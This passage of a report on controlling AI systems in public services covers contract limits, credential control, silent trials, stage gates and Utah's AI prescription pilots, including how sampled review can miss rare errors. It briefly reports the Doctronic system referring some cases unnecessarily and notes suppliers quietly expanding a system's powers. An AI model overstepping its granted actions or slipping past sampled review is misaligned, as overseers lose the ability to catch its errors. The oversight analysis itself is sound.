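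- Security repairs may go in at once if they don't change what the system can do.
- The office can return to the previous version, or stop paying, if the supplier breaks these terms.

The contract should list the actions the system may take and treat any other action as a new power. Otherwise, a supplier could argue that automatic approval isn't new because the system already recommended awards and now only saves staff a click. The contract should also cover defaults, since a supplier could otherwise change "hold until approved" to "send unless stopped" in a settings menu.

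A contract alone states a limit but doesn't enforce it. The supplier can break it by mistake, and the office may find out from a claimant. The office can enforce the most important terms by keeping control of the system's credential. If the account can't approve payments, a new automatic approval feature will fail the first time it runs, and the log will show the attempt. The contract still matters for changes that permissions can't block, such as a new model that makes different recommendations through the same account.

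The right to stop the system is of little use if the office can't work without it. Pausing it at ten in the morning leaves five people with 600 cases, and after two years of approving recommendations, some of the staff may have forgotten how to calculate an award. The office needs a plan for which cases staff will handle by hand and which can wait, and it should practise that plan before a supplier's update forces staff to use it.

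## Pilots and the gradual removal of human review

Reviewing every case is expensive, so an institution may plan from the start to review fewer later. The benefits office might have a caseworker approve every award for three months, then check awards only after the system has paid them, and eventually check only one in ten. This can be a sensible way to find out whether the office still needs her approval, but the office can also stop requiring it without having shown that it was unnecessary.

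### From a silent trial to spot checks

The safest way to test a system is a silent trial, in which it processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs, so its mistakes harm nobody. The benefits office would store the awards the system proposes, let caseworkers decide the same claims as usual, and compare the two afterwards. If the caseworkers never see the proposals, automation bias can't affect the comparison.

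To keep caseworkers from seeing the system's proposals during a silent trial, the office should store them in a database that caseworkers' accounts can't read. It also needs a rule for outputs that somebody ought to act on, such as a warning that a claimant may be suicidal. A silent trial can't show how caseworkers will behave once they see the proposals. The office also learns only the results of the caseworker's choice in cases where the caseworker and the system disagreed.

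| Arrangement | When a person checks | What happens if the system proposes a wrong award |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Later, to compare results | Nothing |
| Review before effect | Before payment | Nothing, if the reviewer catches it |
| Review afterwards | Days or weeks after payment | The claimant gets it until a reviewer corrects it |
| Sampling | After payment, for a share of claims | It usually stands unless the claimant complains |

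The biggest change comes when reviewers start checking awards after payment instead of before it. The system then decides awards rather than just recommending them, and reviewers can only correct its decisions.

Sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose the system settles 2,000 claims a month and gets four of them seriously wrong. A 10% sample has a 66% chance of including none of the four. After three months, the system will have made 12 serious errors, and there is still a 28% chance that the office has found none of them.

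### What makes a pilot a limit

A pilot limits what an AI system is permitted to do only if the pilot has a scope, an end date, stage gates and someone who can stop it. A stage gate is a condition that the pilot must meet before the institution reduces human review. Without stage gates, the institution reduces review on schedule, whatever the pilot's results.

The office can enforce much of this in software. It can set the system's account to expire on the pilot's last day, and it can have the payment service hold every award after the 250th until a named manager approves the next stage. If the end date and the approval requirement exist only in a project plan, the system will keep running past both unless somebody remembers to intervene.

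### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried to remove human review of prescription renewals in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company testing an AI product, if the regulator for that industry agrees. In January 2026 the state announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. Press accounts disagree about the stages, but the contract is public. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) carries signatures from October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

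A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an agreed list. It must refer complicated cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

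The agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The pilot has a defined scope and a 12-month limit, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Its gates are weak, however. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but doesn't set a score that it must reach. The count of 250 patients doesn't measure how well the system performs.

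The count has caused confusion. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement counts patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total and that the state has since changed it. Each group of medications now moves to phase two after 250 prescriptions in that group, with the state's approval.

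The new rule is much stricter. A single group can move on after 250 prescriptions, but with nine groups, for example, physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group left phase one. A patient with four medicines would no longer count only once. The new rule also makes more sense medically, because physicians learn little about how the system handles blood thinners from reviewing 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets.

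The pilot appears to still be in phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* placed it there seven months into the partnership. The article describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but under the agreement physicians review every renewal in that phase.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

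The physician and the system agreed on about 85 out of 100 requests. The physician wanted more information before approving six or seven of the renewals, and would have approved about nine of the requests that the system referred.

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the second physicians reviewed only disputed cases and so could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The figures also imply that second physicians approved only about two thirds of the disputed renewals, compared with the 91% of all renewals that first physicians approved. The disputed cases were evidently more doubtful than average.

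Reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, according to slides that the State of Utah prepared for a board. To establish that, a second physician would also have to review a random sample of the renewals the first one approved. The slides add that the disagreements generally carried mild risks. An earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

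The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, which also sends the state its monthly reports. The company charges $4 for a renewal and, according to its proposal, $39 for a video visit with a physician, so it has good reason to want physicians to spend less time on each renewal. That incentive doesn't show that its physicians were lenient, and they questioned one in 11 recommended renewals, more than a company eager to reach phase two would want. But the state can't tell from the company's own figures whether they should have questioned more.

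Evidence from before the launch doesn't fill that gap. Doctronic's proposal cites a study by its own staff and others in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. But urgent care mostly deals with new problems, while renewing a prescription depends on how a long-term condition has changed. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted the limited evidence and criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

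The results may also soon be out of date. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since some referrals were too cautious. If it does, the renewals that physicians have already reviewed will be weaker evidence of how the new version behaves, and the count towards phase two should arguably restart.

### The licensing board's objection

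The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also disputed that renewals are routine. A physician who renews a prescription may adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

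The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It promised that phase two would begin only after Doctronic had consistently demonstrated safety, and claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks are not met". It also reminded board members that their role was advisory.

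The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well. If physicians review properly, stopping in phase one prevents little harm and ends the safest part of the experiment. But the board also worried about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing renewals in advance, and there the reply relied on benchmarks for which the agreement set no pass mark.

The criticism changed the pilot. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding checks for several other drugs. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that exempted the company from liability for medical malpractice. The office's FAQ now lists flecainide and butalbital, a painkiller ingredient, as removed.

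According to the memo, the system doesn't need every patient's full medical record because the drug list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's recommendation of laboratory tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that was on the list. The memo recommends encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but not requiring either, on the grounds that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain from the pilot.

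### Nolla Health's stricter gates

In October 2026 Utah approved pilots with three more companies. One of them, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system can issue a patient's first prescription. The state has compensated by limiting the app to treating adults with mild to moderate acne, using creams and gels from a fixed list. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the app also excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems.

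Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot. At first, two physicians review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, the system sends prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a sample of at least 10%. To advance, Nolla must show that physicians agree with at least 95% of the system's prescriptions and that the system has missed no "hard stops", which are cases it must refer to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

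HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the first stage at 100 patients and the second at 400. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser put the second at about 500. According to the state's FAQ, the gate applies across "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

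A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions under still tighter gates, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First and repeat prescriptions for acne creams and gels |
| Review before effect | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per group | 250 requests | 100 patients, two physicians each |
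| Review afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | About 400 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Random, monthly | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% would not have met either of the other companies' thresholds. The comparison is rough, because the three systems do different tasks and a request for more information isn't a rejection. Still, the later terms are better because they set a standard that a company can fail to meet.

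Nolla's pilot can also return to having physicians review every prescription. This happens after a severe adverse event or critical failure, which must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Under Doctronic's original agreement, the state could ask for a plan to fix the problem if the company failed to meet its obligations, and could end the agreement if the plan was inadequate.

### What 100 or 250 good cases prove

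Suppose physicians find no serious errors in a pilot's first cases. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a rate remains plausible until that chance falls below 5%. The highest plausible rate is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 later cases at that rate |
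|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot hasn't shown that it is. A rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for an acne cream that irritates the skin, but not for a blood thinner. A pilot therefore needs more cases when errors do more harm, which makes Utah's smaller first stage for acne defensible.

Agreement rates are just as uncertain. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. If the state required at least 95 agreements in 100, a system with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would fail about 8% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the state could allow at most one disagreement in 100.

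Legion's gate is far harder to pass by luck than one that requires 95 agreements in 100. It allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, so a system with a true agreement rate of 95% would pass about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 62% for the other gate.

A gate also needs a rule about repeat attempts. If a company that fails can try again with its next 100 patients, a system with a true rate of 90% has a 45% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. To prevent this, the institution could count all the cases so far, or require the company to fix the system and start a new, larger test.

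The strength of the rule about missed hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If five of the first 100 patients are ineligible and the system catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. If there are 20 such patients and it catches them all, the rate could still be as high as 14%. Nolla could get better evidence by adding test cases that describe patients who are pregnant or have severe acne, since waiting for enough real ones would take a long time.

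### Agreement with physicians is not correctness

All these calculations assume that the physician is right, but a physician who reads only what the system collected will miss whatever the system missed. In Utah, reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a patient has begun to faint when she stands up, and the system never asks about fainting. The physician sees no sign of a problem and approves the renewal, and the pilot counts this dangerous renewal as a case where the AI and the physician agreed.

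The reviewer also usually knows what the system recommended, which makes them more likely to agree even when the recommendation is wrong. In a silent trial, the physician would decide without seeing the recommendation.

Easy cases can produce high agreement too. If physicians would approve 96% of all requests, a program that approved everything would reach 96% agreement and pass a 95% gate while missing every request they would refuse. An institution should report agreement separately for the cases physicians would refuse. If there are only four of those in 100, it needs more cases to measure that agreement reliably.

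When a physician disagrees with the system, the system isn't always wrong. Two careful physicians may differ over whether a patient needs a blood test before a prescription is renewed, and the system may have been right to renew it. Requiring near-perfect agreement before human review is reduced could exclude a good system or pressure company physicians to stop objecting.

The state would have to follow patients to find out whether the renewals were right. It could compare their later hospital admissions and test results with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor. It could also have an independent physician interview a random sample of patients without seeing the system's notes, which would reveal the questions the system failed to ask. Doctronic only has to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, and a patient who faints at home may never connect the fainting with her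 online renewal.

### The US federal exemption for pilots

Federal agencies, too, can test high-impact AI under lighter rules. Memorandum M-25-21 exempts a pilot from its minimum safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and tracks it centrally. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, notify people and let them choose whether to take part.

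There is a reasonable case for the pilot exemption. An agency can't fully test a system without using it on real applicants, and a small pilot with willing participants limits the harm. But the exemption relaxes the safeguards when the agency knows least about the system. An agency in a hurry may also decide that few of the safeguards are practicable.

Consent protects people only if they have a real alternative. If the benefits office offers an AI decision today or a caseworker's in ten weeks, a claimant who can't pay her rent will choose the AI. Volunteers may also be more comfortable with computers or have simpler claims than the people who decline, so a good result among volunteers doesn't show how the system would treat the others. In its May memo, Utah acknowledges a similar uncertainty about who chooses to use Doctronic.

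The federal conditions don't require a pilot to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. An agency must apply the full safeguards once the project stops being a pilot, which gives it a reason to keep calling the project a pilot. The chief AI officer could prevent this by certifying each pilot for a fixed number of people and months, and refusing to renew the certification without results.

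### Do pilots become permanent?

Critics worry that pilots become permanent by default. Patients start to rely on the service and the company builds a business on it. Each extension then looks like a small step compared with taking the service away. HMRC's travel-data scheme shows a related danger. Its wider rollout kept the pilot's data matching but moved the early payroll check that had protected claimants.

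Some of the evidence from Utah supports this worry. Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the state now says in its FAQ that it may grant two, so a one-year experiment could last three years. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, and Nolla's medical adviser would like to treat patients as young as 13. Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic already advertises in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* that it has authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", although physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

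But Utah tightened the pilot while it was running. The state made the first gate harder to pass and removed two drugs. After seven months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state also set up a working group with the licensing board, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews at Nolla.

An expiry date helps because someone has to justify continuing the pilot. Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026, and the state says any continuation would be a separate decision, not an automatic renewal. If the state does nothing, the exemption lapses and the ordinary licensing rules apply again. A pilot without an expiry date continues until someone objects, and the people best placed to object may not know it exists.

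The state may not have the evidence it needs by that date. A year in phase one shows how the system performs when a physician checks each renewal beforehand, but not what happens when renewals reach patients unchecked. The state could reasonably extend the pilot to find out, but it should describe the extension as more testing, not as a finding that the system is safe.

Returning to full review also has to be practical. Suppose Nolla reaches the sampling stage and physicians check 200 of its 2,000 prescriptions a month. If a serious injury sends the pilot back to full review, the company will need ten times as many reviews, or 20 times if two physicians must check each prescription. Unless it has kept enough physicians available, patients will wait, and the company and the state will face pressure to end the full review early.

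Outside evaluation addresses a different weakness, that the company supplies most of the evidence about itself. Stevens (2026) reported the change in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. According to the state's FAQ, approved third parties will vet new proposals, and independent auditors and academic organisations will examine records of the systems' decisions and test their safeguards.

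This is an improvement on monthly reports from the company, but records of decisions contain only the system's questions and the patient's answers. An evaluator who can't contact patients or see their later medical records will miss the same omissions that the reviewing physicians miss. The evaluator also needs to be free to choose which cases to examine and to publish unfavourable results, especially since the state office that approves evaluators has a legal duty to foster innovation as well as to protect the public.

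The evaluation must also be ready before the decision on whether to extend the pilot. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state has to make that decision before the 12 months are over, but the company's final report on harms, complaints and legal action isn't due until 30 days after the agreement ends. An independent report would therefore have to be ready before the company's own.
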